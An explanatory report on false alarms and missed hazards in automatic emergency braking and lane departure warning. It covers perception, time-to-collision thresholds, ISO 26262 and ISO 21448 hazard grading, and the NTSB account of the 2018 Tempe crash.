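# False alarms and missed hazards in automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning

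## What the two systems decide, and the two ways they can be wrong

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane departure warning (LDW) are driver assistance systems on most new cars. AEB brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision. LDW alerts the driver when the car is leaving its lane without signalling, but does not steer. Both use a camera behind the windscreen, and AEB often uses radar as well. The driver remains responsible for the car. The European Union has required AEB on all new cars since 2024. The evidence for AEB comes from crash records. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, in which cars with AEB and forward collision warning had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

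Many times a second, each system uses sensor readings to decide whether to act. It can raise a false alarm by acting when there is no hazard, or miss a hazard by failing to act. Following one decision from start to finish is the easiest way to see where these errors come from.

### A braking decision, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary van 28 metres ahead. Its camera captures a van-like shape, and its radar receives an echo. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* explains that in production cars the camera helps to identify the object, the radar measures its distance and closing speed, and software combines the readings into one estimate that is more reliable than either alone.

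Detection works on one frame at a time, meaning a single camera image or radar scan. Tracking then links detections across successive frames, so that a van seen in two images is treated as the same van, with one identity and one speed. Together they make up perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a list of objects. According to Lakomicki (2018), in *Démarche incrémentale pour qualifier la fiabilité du système de perception*, a doctoral thesis prepared at Renault, a sensor passes an object on only after detecting it several times. This rule filters out brief detections but adds a short delay.

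An object on the list matters only if the car is going to hit it, so the software projects the car's course forward as a corridor and looks for objects inside it. The shape of that corridor alone can cause either error. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking channel, with its own laser scanner, built for an automated research vehicle. On a tight bend, a corridor that is too narrow along its outer edge includes an obstacle only when the car is too close to stop, and one that is too wide includes kerbs and parked cars. In simulations with a static obstacle at the outer edge, the system detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision when the corridor matched the area the car's body would sweep through as it turned. With a parallelogram-shaped region it detected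 the obstacle too late, and with a simpler strip it often missed it.

The next quantity is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. For the van it is 28 metres divided by 13.9 metres per second, or 2.0 seconds. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) says that the software usually computes time to collision from radar data, assuming constant speed or constant acceleration, and compares it with a fixed threshold, usually 2 seconds. Below the threshold the driver gets a warning, and the car brakes if the driver does not respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, of the camera supplier Mobileye, put the activation point of 2018 systems at between 1 and 2 seconds. Mihalascu writes that in current cars a light, a sound or a brief pre-charge of the brakes may come before hard braking, and that in many models the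 driver can cancel the intervention by steering or accelerating.

Time to collision is an incomplete measure of danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at 9.99. The gap closes by a centimetre a second, so a system with a 2-second threshold does nothing until the cars are 2 centimetres apart. If the front car then brakes, the system will almost certainly respond too late. AEB responds to the collision it currently predicts and doesn't account for one that might result from a change in the traffic.

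### A lane warning, step by step

LDW reaches its decision in fewer steps. Software searches the camera image for painted markings and fits a line or curve to each side of the lane. It then estimates the distance from the car's wheels to the nearer marking, and often the time to crossing, which is that distance divided by the speed of sideways drift. A car 40 centimetres from the line and drifting at half a metre per second will cross in 0.8 seconds. If the distance or time falls below a threshold, the software checks the turn signal. If the signal is on, the software treats the crossing as intentional and gives no warning. Otherwise, it warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration in the wheel.

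Lane departure warning uses the turn signal as a rough indicator of the driver's intention. A driver who changes lane deliberately without signalling gets an alert, and one who signals and then drifts the wrong way may get none. The system also has less sensor data to fall back on than AEB, because automotive radar does not normally detect paint. Lakomicki lists partly or completely worn markings among the road conditions that can mislead an automated car, and a warning system depends on the same markings.

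### Four outcomes, with some shading

Crossing what the system does with whether the hazard is real gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | Automatic emergency braking | Lane departure warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Brakes for a stopped van that the driver has not noticed | Alerts a drowsy driver who drifts over the line |
| Correct silence | Does nothing about a car parked beside the road | Does nothing while the car keeps its lane or changes lane with the signal on |
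| False positive | Brakes for a manhole cover | Alerts at a tar seam that resembles a marking |
| False negative | Does not brake for a pedestrian, or brakes too late to help | Gives no alert because the marking has worn away |

A false positive is a reaction when no hazard is present. A nuisance activation is an unneeded reaction to a real object or lane crossing, such as braking behind a car that is about to turn off the road when the driver has already allowed for the turn. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, also names false alarms and nuisance alerts as separate problems for warning systems.

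In a simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) found that drivers respond differently to random false alarms and to unneeded alarms they can understand. The 64 drivers met the same 17 traffic events, five of which required them to act. One group had a collision warning that sounded only for those five. Two groups had systems that were right for five alarms in 17, or 29%. In one of these groups, the other 12 alarms came at random. In the other, they accompanied real but harmless events, such as a vehicle parking ahead. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, while understandable ones fostered both, even though the two systems were equally accurate. (Lees and Lee call the understandable kind "unnecessary" and use "nuisance" for alarms that the designer did not intend, such as those for roadside objects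 on bends.) The drivers were aged 20 to 35 and met alarms far more often than they would on a road, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The finding is still a reason to count the two kinds separately.

False negatives also come in two kinds, the missed hazard and the late reaction. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), a study of braking systems that also receive radio messages from other vehicles, counts braking as late if it starts after the time-to-brake point, the last moment at which braking can still avoid the crash. It attributes late braking to late detection of the other vehicle, rules that withhold braking while the driver can still steer clear, a time-to-collision threshold that opens the braking window too late, or a change in either vehicle's heading inside that window. Only late detection is a perception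 problem. The steering rule and the threshold are design choices, so a car that crashes because of them has worked as designed.

### Wrong frames, wrong tracks and feared events

Perception software makes small mistakes constantly. Safety engineers start from the outcomes that must not happen at the level of the whole vehicle, rather than trying to prevent every mistake. Such an outcome is called a "feared event", a translation of *événement redouté*, from the French discipline of *sûreté de fonctionnement* (dependability engineering), which covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Clarhaut (2009), in a thesis on the design of automation systems, dates the discipline's first studies to the 1950s, in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. Clarhaut defines a feared event as the consequence of a failure, or a sequence of failures, that leaves a system stuck unless someone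 repairs it. The term is deliberately broad, ranging from undesirable events, such as an untimely alarm, to catastrophic ones that can kill.

A definition written for road vehicles does not require anything to break. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, also oversees automated road transport. Its *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) defines a feared event as an undesirable event that can bring about a dangerous situation and, under certain conditions, an accident. The guide counts as a malfunction both the failure of a part and a functional limitation, meaning conditions that the system does not handle properly although every part works. It covers vehicles that drive themselves, but its definition suits AEB well, because a car that brakes for a shadow usually has nothing wrong with its hardware. Needless braking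 on an empty road only annoys the driver, but with a lorry close behind it may cause a collision. Hazard analyses therefore rate each event by severity, exposure and controllability.

Lakomicki lists four feared effects for automatic braking: repeated needless braking, hard needless braking, no braking when it is needed, and braking that is too weak. For LDW, the counterparts are an alert without cause and a lane departure without an alert.

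Several steps lie between a sensor mistake and any of these events, and an error can disappear at each step. A wrong frame is a single image or scan in which the software reports something that is not there or misses something that is. A wrong track is a record of an object that has its identity, speed or direction wrong over many frames. Only a wrong vehicle action, meaning a needless, missing, weak or late intervention, is a feared event.

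In one of Lakomicki's cases, the detections were of real objects but the track was wrong. A test car drove past a row of small posts on a pavement, spaced so that they went by at close to the sensors' sampling frequency. The software linked them into one unknown object moving at the car's own speed. When the car reached a pedestrian standing beside a post, the software merged the two and assigned the pedestrian the speed of the imaginary object. The pedestrian then shifted slightly towards the road, with no apparent intention of crossing, and the predicted path ran into the car's lane, so the system requested emergency braking. In another case, the car was descending a steep ramp into an underground car park, and the software mistook a manhole cover at the bottom for a stationary vehicle because it had not allowed for the slope. The preliminary risk analysis did not include either case.

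Most errors have no consequences. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, which models the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the braking decision. A phantom object in the next lane may change nothing because it is outside the car's path. An object perceived as 10 metres too far away can matter as much as one missed entirely, since both errors make a dangerous situation look safe. In their German motorway data, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and kept the brakes on throughout. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe rear-end collision only if the following car was less than 20 metres behind.

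Error rates per frame are therefore a poor guide to feared events. Oboril and colleagues ran an academic object detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three misses serious enough to cause severe injury, which together lasted 17 frames. In their model, these are 17 errors, but a driver would count three at most. They acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as a hundred misses of five frames each, although the two are very different on the road.

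### Moving the threshold

Raising the time-to-collision threshold from 1 second to 2 makes the car brake earlier, which prevents more crashes but also causes braking in more situations that would not have ended in one. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) examined this tradeoff in simulations of vehicles that receive collision alerts over a mobile network. Higher thresholds left fewer collisions undetected or detected late but produced more false positives, and the study concludes that reliable detection requires accepting many false positives. Alerts also need to come earlier than automatic braking. An alert 3 seconds before impact did not leave the driver time to stop.

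The trade-off gets harder with speed because braking must start earlier, while the time needed to steer around an obstacle hardly changes. A car that closes on a stationary object at speed *v* and brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which corresponds to a time to collision of *v*/2*a*. With strong braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 100 km/h. A threshold of 1 second is enough at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the car still hits the object at about 65 km/h. Moving 1.8 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.85 seconds. Above roughly 50 km/h, the system must therefore start braking while an attentive driver could still swerve if it is to prevent the crash. Braking this early protects inattentive drivers, but it is a nuisance to attentive drivers who would have steered around the object.

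The system mostly has to guess which kind of driver is at the wheel. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) tested the benefit of knowing the driver's reaction time. It counts a warning as a false alarm if the driver would have reacted in time anyway, which this report calls a nuisance activation. In simulation, timing warnings to each driver's own reaction time cut the false alarm rate to 29.5%, from almost twice that when the timing was based on the whole population. The trade-off between false alarms and accidents remained. Better information lowers both errors, but the designer still has to choose a threshold that sets how much of each to accept.

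Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that abrupt braking frightens the driver and risks a collision from behind, so manufacturers generally tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false positives and accept a higher rate of false negatives. They propose braking earlier and more gently, which does little harm when the system is wrong and so lets it act on weaker evidence. They were promoting their own design, and their estimate that it would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes was a projection.

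### An invented year of driving

Real emergencies are so rare that even a tiny false positive rate can make most automatic brakings false. The figures in this example are invented. A car covers 20,000 km a year at an average of 40 km/h, which takes 500 hours. Its AEB makes ten decisions a second, or 18 million a year. If it wrongly starts to brake in one decision out of ten million, it brakes falsely 1.8 times a year. Suppose also that once every 200,000 km, or 0.1 times a year, the driver meets a real emergency in which only AEB would prevent the crash. Even if the system never misses one, it brakes 1.9 times a year, and about 95% of those brakings are false.

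For false brakings to be only as common as justified ones, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 180 million decisions. Requiring three consecutive frames to agree doesn't reliably achieve this, because errors in successive frames are not independent. If they were, an error rate of one frame in a thousand would produce three wrong frames in a row once in a billion decisions, or about once in 55 years of this driving. But a manhole cover that resembles a car in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so the rule delays the false braking by a fraction of a second without preventing it. False positives caused by persistent features of the road have to be removed in perception or in the predicted path.

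Warning systems have operated with much higher false alarm rates. In a US field test that Lees and Lee cite, 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning switched on. They received about one warning per 100 miles, with false alarms at a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles. Over the hypothetical car's 20,000 km, that would be about 56 false alarms a year, or one a week, compared with 1.8 false brakings. Drivers may tolerate an unnecessary beep once a week, but unnecessary hard braking that often would be dangerous, and no manufacturer could sell such a system.

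## A hazard analysis of automatic emergency braking

After engineers list the feared events of an AEB system, they have to decide how much effort each one deserves. For faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, the industry uses ISO 26262, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An early step in the standard, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, gives each hazardous event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous design and testing. Events that fall short of an A get the label QM, for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

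Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, explain that most carmakers do not publish their grades, for competitive and liability reasons. Their own analysis of a generic 40-foot city bus, which the Volpe Center prepared for the US Federal Transit Administration, is public and includes AEB. Unlike a car, the bus has standing passengers and a professional driver, but the method is the same. For AEB, they took the eight commands that the system's controller can issue and looked for ways each could do harm, such as a brake request that is too strong because the controller has the wrong vehicle speed. They found 60 unsafe commands and 81 ways these could arise. At the vehicle level, the braking hazards among these are too much braking, too little braking and no braking.

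### Severity, exposure and controllability

The harm from excessive braking depends on the traffic, so analysts first pair the hazard with an operational situation to form a hazardous event. They then rate the event on three scales.

| Class | Severity (harm to people) | Exposure (chance of being in the situation) | Controllability (chance to avert the harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
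| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (none) | High | (none) |

Exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in the relevant situation, such as on a motorway with traffic close behind, when the system fails. It does not measure how often the system fails. Controllability covers everyone who could still prevent the harm, including the driver of the car behind. On Becker and colleagues' rough scale, controllability is C2 if 90 to 99% of drivers could avert the harm and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

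The standard prints the result for every combination in a matrix, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out a shortcut that adds the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less, or any combination that contains a zero, gives no ASIL. Each class on any scale is therefore worth one grade. An analyst could exploit this to lower a grade by describing a situation so narrowly (a wet bend, at dusk, with a lorry behind) that it almost never occurs. ISO 26262 requires situations broad enough to avoid this.

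### Full braking with traffic behind

In one hazardous scenario, a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway with another car close behind when its AEB brakes fully without cause. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common and being closely followed somewhat less so, which suggests an exposure of E3. The driver in front could cancel the braking with the accelerator, but would first have to understand what was happening, and the driver behind has perhaps a second to react, so controllability is C3. The ratings sum to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

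Each of these choices is open to argument. For someone who commutes on a crowded motorway, exposure is arguably E4, which raises the grade to D. If the likely injuries are survivable, severity is S2 and the grade falls to B. Becker and colleagues grade excessive braking by the bus's AEB as C. They also cite SAE J2980, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, which puts excessive braking in cars at B to C. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under D and others under C. The published grades therefore range from B to D, all of which require far more than ordinary quality control.

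### No braking before a stopped car

If the same car approaches a stationary queue and the AEB does nothing, severity is again S3. Exposure is E4 because drivers meet stopped traffic on almost every trip. The hazard's rating therefore depends on controllability.

If AEB fails to brake for a queue, the brake pedal still works and the driver is still responsible for braking, just as in a car without AEB. On this argument the failure adds no danger, so the event is controllable in general (C0) and gets no ASIL. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, a paper from BMW and its partners, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to all systems at Levels 0 to 2 of SAE's scale of driving automation, where the driver supervises throughout. AEB is a Level 0 system. They write that once a simple limiter has removed the interventions that could overwhelm a driver, the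 driver can most likely handle the remaining failures, which then need only quality management or no measures under ISO 26262.

If controllability is rated C1 (simply controllable) instead of C0, the sum is 8 and the event gets an ASIL B. The C0 rating is also somewhat circular, because AEB matters only when the driver has not braked, yet the rating relies on the driver to brake when AEB doesn't. An analyst could instead count only the moments when the driver has looked away. Controllability is then C3, but such moments are very rare (once in ten years in the invented example of the previous section), so exposure drops to E1 and the sum is 7, an ASIL A. The same missed braking can therefore rate anything from no ASIL to ASIL B, depending on how the analyst frames it.

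Published grades for missed or weak braking vary even more. Becker and colleagues give the bus's AEB a B for insufficient braking and a C for loss of braking, although they note that a failed assistance system is easier to cope with than a failed brake. SAE J2980 gives a range from QM to D for insufficient braking in cars, but that range includes faults in the brakes themselves, where pressing the pedal may not help.

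Allegra's 2018 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Functional Safety for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, assigns grades as high as ASIL D. It considers a car travelling at 50 to 70 km/h whose AEB brakes too weakly when another vehicle cuts in. Exposure is E4 throughout. Severity is S1 for impacts from 10 km/h, S2 from 25 and S3 from 45, and controllability is given the same number as severity. If the car must brake from 70 km/h at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, braking at 4.5 leads to an impact at 22 km/h, graded QM. Braking at 3 leads to an impact at 44 km/h, graded B, and braking at 2.5 to one at 49 km/h, graded D. The controllability ratings are the weak point, because impact speed measures how bad a crash is and has little bearing on whether the driver could have prevented it by braking. The thesis also identifies excessive braking as a hazard but does not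 grade it.

### Drivers who come to rely on the system

The claim that a missed braking leaves the car no worse off than one without AEB holds only if having the system doesn't change how the driver behaves.

A simple model shows how much less careful drivers would have to become to cancel the benefit of AEB. Suppose a driver without AEB fails to brake for a fraction *d* of hazards, and AEB misses a fraction *m* of them. If the two failures are independent, a car with AEB crashes in *d* × *m* of cases. If the driver relaxes and overlooks hazards *r* times as often, the crash rate becomes *r* × *d* × *m*, which is higher than *d* once *r* exceeds 1/*m*. An AEB that misses a fifth of hazards therefore still reduces crashes unless the driver becomes five times as careless. If it misses nine in ten, as it might in conditions that defeat its sensors, an increase of about 11% in carelessness cancels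 the benefit. Fog or darkness can also impair both the driver and the camera, so the failures are not independent and the system is less useful than the formula suggests.

The argument therefore holds on average but is weakest in the conditions where the system works worst, and drivers are poorly placed to recognise those conditions. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that perception software outperforms people at some tasks and does much worse at others, so drivers struggle to predict when it will fail. Software updates can also change its behaviour overnight. This reasoning about what drivers can know doesn't provide a figure for *r*. For AEB alone, *r* is probably close to 1, because the system activates too rarely for most drivers to come to rely on it. Reliance is a greater worry when the same car also steers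 and holds its speed, because that gives the driver a daily reason to look away.

### What the rating does to the design

Each graded hazard leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the highest grade of the hazards it addresses. Becker and colleagues derive eight AEB goals, including preventing excessive braking in all operating conditions (C), providing the correct level of braking (B) and making sure the driver can override the system (A).

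The simplest way to meet the goal on excessive braking is to limit the braking the system can apply. A limiter works without detecting what is on the road, so engineers can build and test it with the ordinary methods of ISO 26262. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes for no reason at 8 metres per second squared, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard. If the false braking continues, the cars collide with a speed difference of 43 km/h. If a limiter ends it after one second, the first car loses 29 km/h, and the gap never falls below 8 metres.

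The limiter restricts justified braking as much as unjustified braking. With the same one-second limit, a car heading for a stationary queue at 100 km/h hits it at 71 km/h. Allegra describes how ISO 22839, a standard for collision mitigation systems, addresses this problem in the early stage of braking, which it calls speed reduction braking. The system may not start this braking when the time to collision is above 4 seconds. For at least the first half-second, average deceleration may not exceed 4 metres per second squared at speeds above 72 km/h, with a somewhat higher limit at lower speeds. After that it may rise to 6. These limits delay strong braking until the system has had time to gather more evidence.

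On a bus, the limit also has to protect the people on board. Becker and colleagues cite early research in which standing passengers facing forward without support lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g. Braking that gently from 50 km/h takes about 75 metres, compared with 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared. The system therefore has to start braking much sooner, and they warn that a faster-reacting system may inherently produce more false positives. They also accept that a limit chosen for the passengers may leave the bus unable to avoid a pedestrian.

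Requiring sensors to agree before the car brakes is another common safeguard, and it too reduces false braking but increases missed hazards. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss two hazards in a thousand, independently of one another. If the car brakes only when both report an object, it misses about four hazards in a thousand. If either is enough, it misses about four in a million. If the sensors also report ghost objects independently and at the same rate, these figures are reversed for false braking. Since false braking carries the stricter ASIL, designers who follow the ratings will tend to require both.

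The driver's override makes a false braking more controllable, which lowers its hazard grade, but a driver who presses the accelerator by reflex can cancel braking that was needed.

### When nothing has failed

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from a system's specification. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example. If nobody has specified that an automated car should slow down for them, the standard doesn't cover a car that fails to. A ghost object raises the same problem, because it can appear when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 fills this gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Its introduction explains that automated functions now depend on sensing and complex algorithms (ISO, 2022).

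Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise the chain of causes behind the standard. It starts with a functional insufficiency, which is either a flaw in the specification (such as too short a detection range) or a limit on performance (such as a detector that misses too many obstacles). When a triggering condition, such as bad weather or an obstacle of unusual appearance, activates the insufficiency, the vehicle behaves hazardously. This leads to harm only if the situation allows it and nobody averts it. A single missed frame seldom causes harm, because the car can compensate by braking harder a moment later. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on AEB, which can itself be a triggering condition or make the hazardous behaviour harder to control.

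A hazard analysis begins with the vehicle's behaviour. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) names both AEB hazards: a collision because the car could not brake fully before an obstacle, and emergency braking caused by a false detection. It uses the severity, exposure and controllability scales but assigns no ASIL. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the filter that ISO 21448 applies instead. A behaviour needs no further analysis if every hazard it can cause is either harmless or controllable in general. Unintended braking needs further analysis because it can cause rear-end collisions and throw occupants over, which are neither harmless nor controllable in general. Missed braking can be excluded at this step if the analyst accepts the argument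 that it is controllable in general (C0).

Engineers then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Steel plates, shadows or the foot of a steep ramp might trigger false braking, while low sun, spray or an overturned lorry might lead to missed braking. The 2023 analysis adds one triggering condition at a time to the normal operating conditions, so that the cause of any hazardous behaviour is clear. If a condition is too dangerous, the developers change the system or restrict where it operates, then repeat the analysis.

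The scenarios found in this way are known, so engineers can reproduce them on a track, in simulation or with recorded data. Unknown scenarios are harder to test because the analysis can miss them. Lakomicki's manhole cover and row of posts were missing from the preliminary risk analysis and turned up only in driving. The standard therefore also recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods, and it requires monitoring after the cars go on sale.

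How much driving is enough depends on the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the developers commit to staying below. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's AEB example. False braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the total distance driven in a country by its yearly number of rear-end collisions gives the benchmark. If false brakings occur at random and independently, the distance that a test fleet must cover without a single one is

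distance = −ln(*α*) / *A*

where *A* is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. Suppose drivers cause one rear-end collision every 2 million km, and *α* is 5%. The fleet then has to drive 6 million km. One false braking on the way fails the test, and the developers may not simply extend it, because repeated chances would let bad systems through.

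The benchmark is strict, since most false brakings cause no collision. The standard lets developers account for this by multiplying probabilities. If another vehicle is dangerously close in one false braking out of ten, and its driver fails to avoid a crash in one out of five of those cases, a false braking every 40,000 km would cause no more collisions than the benchmark allows. The required test distance would fall to 120,000 km. The hypothetical car in the previous section, which brakes falsely about every 11,000 km, would still be far from acceptable. Both the 40,000 km limit and the test distance depend on the two probabilities, which can change with the system and the traffic around it.

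*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method behind the standard's example for missed braking. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. The car meets it if a stationary object blocks the road less than once per 100 km and the car fails to detect fewer than one in a thousand of these objects in time. The first figure needs evidence from traffic data and the second from sensor tests. Gathering both takes much less driving than waiting for collisions.

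The analysis assumes a car with no driver to fall back on. If the car had a driver who overlooked one object in 2,000, the driver alone would have a collision every 200,000 km. That already meets the target, so an AEB that detected nothing would pass. This calculation expresses in numbers the claim that a missed braking is no worse than having no system. Pressure to reduce misses probably comes mostly from elsewhere, such as Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, which tests whether cars brake for a stationary car ahead.

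### Is false braking a matter of safety or of comfort?

Some engineers would dispute the weight that both standards give to false braking. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Intel Labs, describes a monitor that checks an automated car's perception. The paper says ghost objects "are not considered to be safety-critical", although they may make the ride less comfortable through unnecessary braking or swerving. Missed objects can cause collisions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues say endless false braking could make the car in their example useless but never unsafe.

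Molloy and McDermid take the opposite view, arguing that an AEB that brakes with no obstacle ahead could cause a rear-end collision and that this raises the risk even if an attentive driver can cope. They compare a function that is absent, one that acts when it should not and one that acts wrongly, and think braking with no obstacle is the case most likely to set a limit on perception errors.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each side left out. The road in Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example has a single lane, one automated car and some stationary objects, so no following car can hit the automated one. Buerkle and colleagues focused on errors that could make a planned manoeuvre unsafe for the automated car. A later study by Oboril and colleagues, including Buerkle, found that a one-second false alarm on a motorway could cause a severe collision if the following car was close enough.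 The view that false alarms are a matter of comfort is hard to defend for AEB, which brakes hard and in mixed traffic, and drivers have since told US investigators about crashes after false braking.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye write that keeping false positives very rare means accepting more misses. They add that false positives are much more dangerous at high speed, and that the AEB systems of 2018 therefore operated only at low speed. Above that limit, the systems missed every hazard by design. These misses involved no perception error, so a test of the detector would not have shown them.

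### With no driver to brake

The C0 argument doesn't hold without a driver. A missed braking before a stopped car is now rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* notes more generally that some systems move to higher grades as drivers become less available to help. Becker and colleagues found that their bus ratings were comparable to those for cars largely because a trained operator offset the greater danger to pedestrians, and they doubt that this would hold at Levels 4 and 5. False braking is no safer than before, because the driver behind is in the same position and nobody in the car in front can cancel the braking. Designers can therefore no longer accept more misses to reduce false positives, and a tight limit on braking force is no longer a safe default.

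Safety analysis becomes harder at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the system asks for help. Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind BMW's first such system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, but Werling and colleagues argue that perception cannot meet that standard. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most a metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation. Engineers then need to know how often violations occur, and measuring that by testing the finished car on the road would take a large fleet many years.

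Their way round this is redundancy that engineers can measure piece by piece. In a simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors (camera, radar and laser scanner) detect a pedestrian, so no single sensor can cause either a missed braking or a false one. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss is

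*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing the same thing by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinded two of them together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the difference. Betschinske and colleagues therefore insist on an analysis of shared causes of failure before anyone claims credit for redundancy, and they mention statistical models that allow sensor errors to be correlated.

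## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian missed by a system built to avoid false alarms

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber had restricted how the system could brake in an emergency because it was worried about false alarms. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted AEB whenever it was controlling the car.

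The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs and camera footage to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h, the speed limit. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner), and none of them reported a fault. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her about 107 metres ahead.

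| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
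| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels alone don't explain why the car kept going. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the classification, so the predicted path of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally follow that lane. The history recorded where the sensors had already located the object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new.

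With no tracking history, the software usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. Even if the software had labelled her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed, and only while the label stayed the same.

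At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane, the plan no longer worked, and the system first registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, treats the crash as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which the car failed to resolve conflicting sensor information in time. The paper acknowledges that this simplifies the case. The logs suggest a more specific problem, since the car did not need a correct label to brake. Any object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down, and the software discarded the position data that would have revealed this movement.

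Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with a version from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because this same crash had exposed the problem, the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual encounters.

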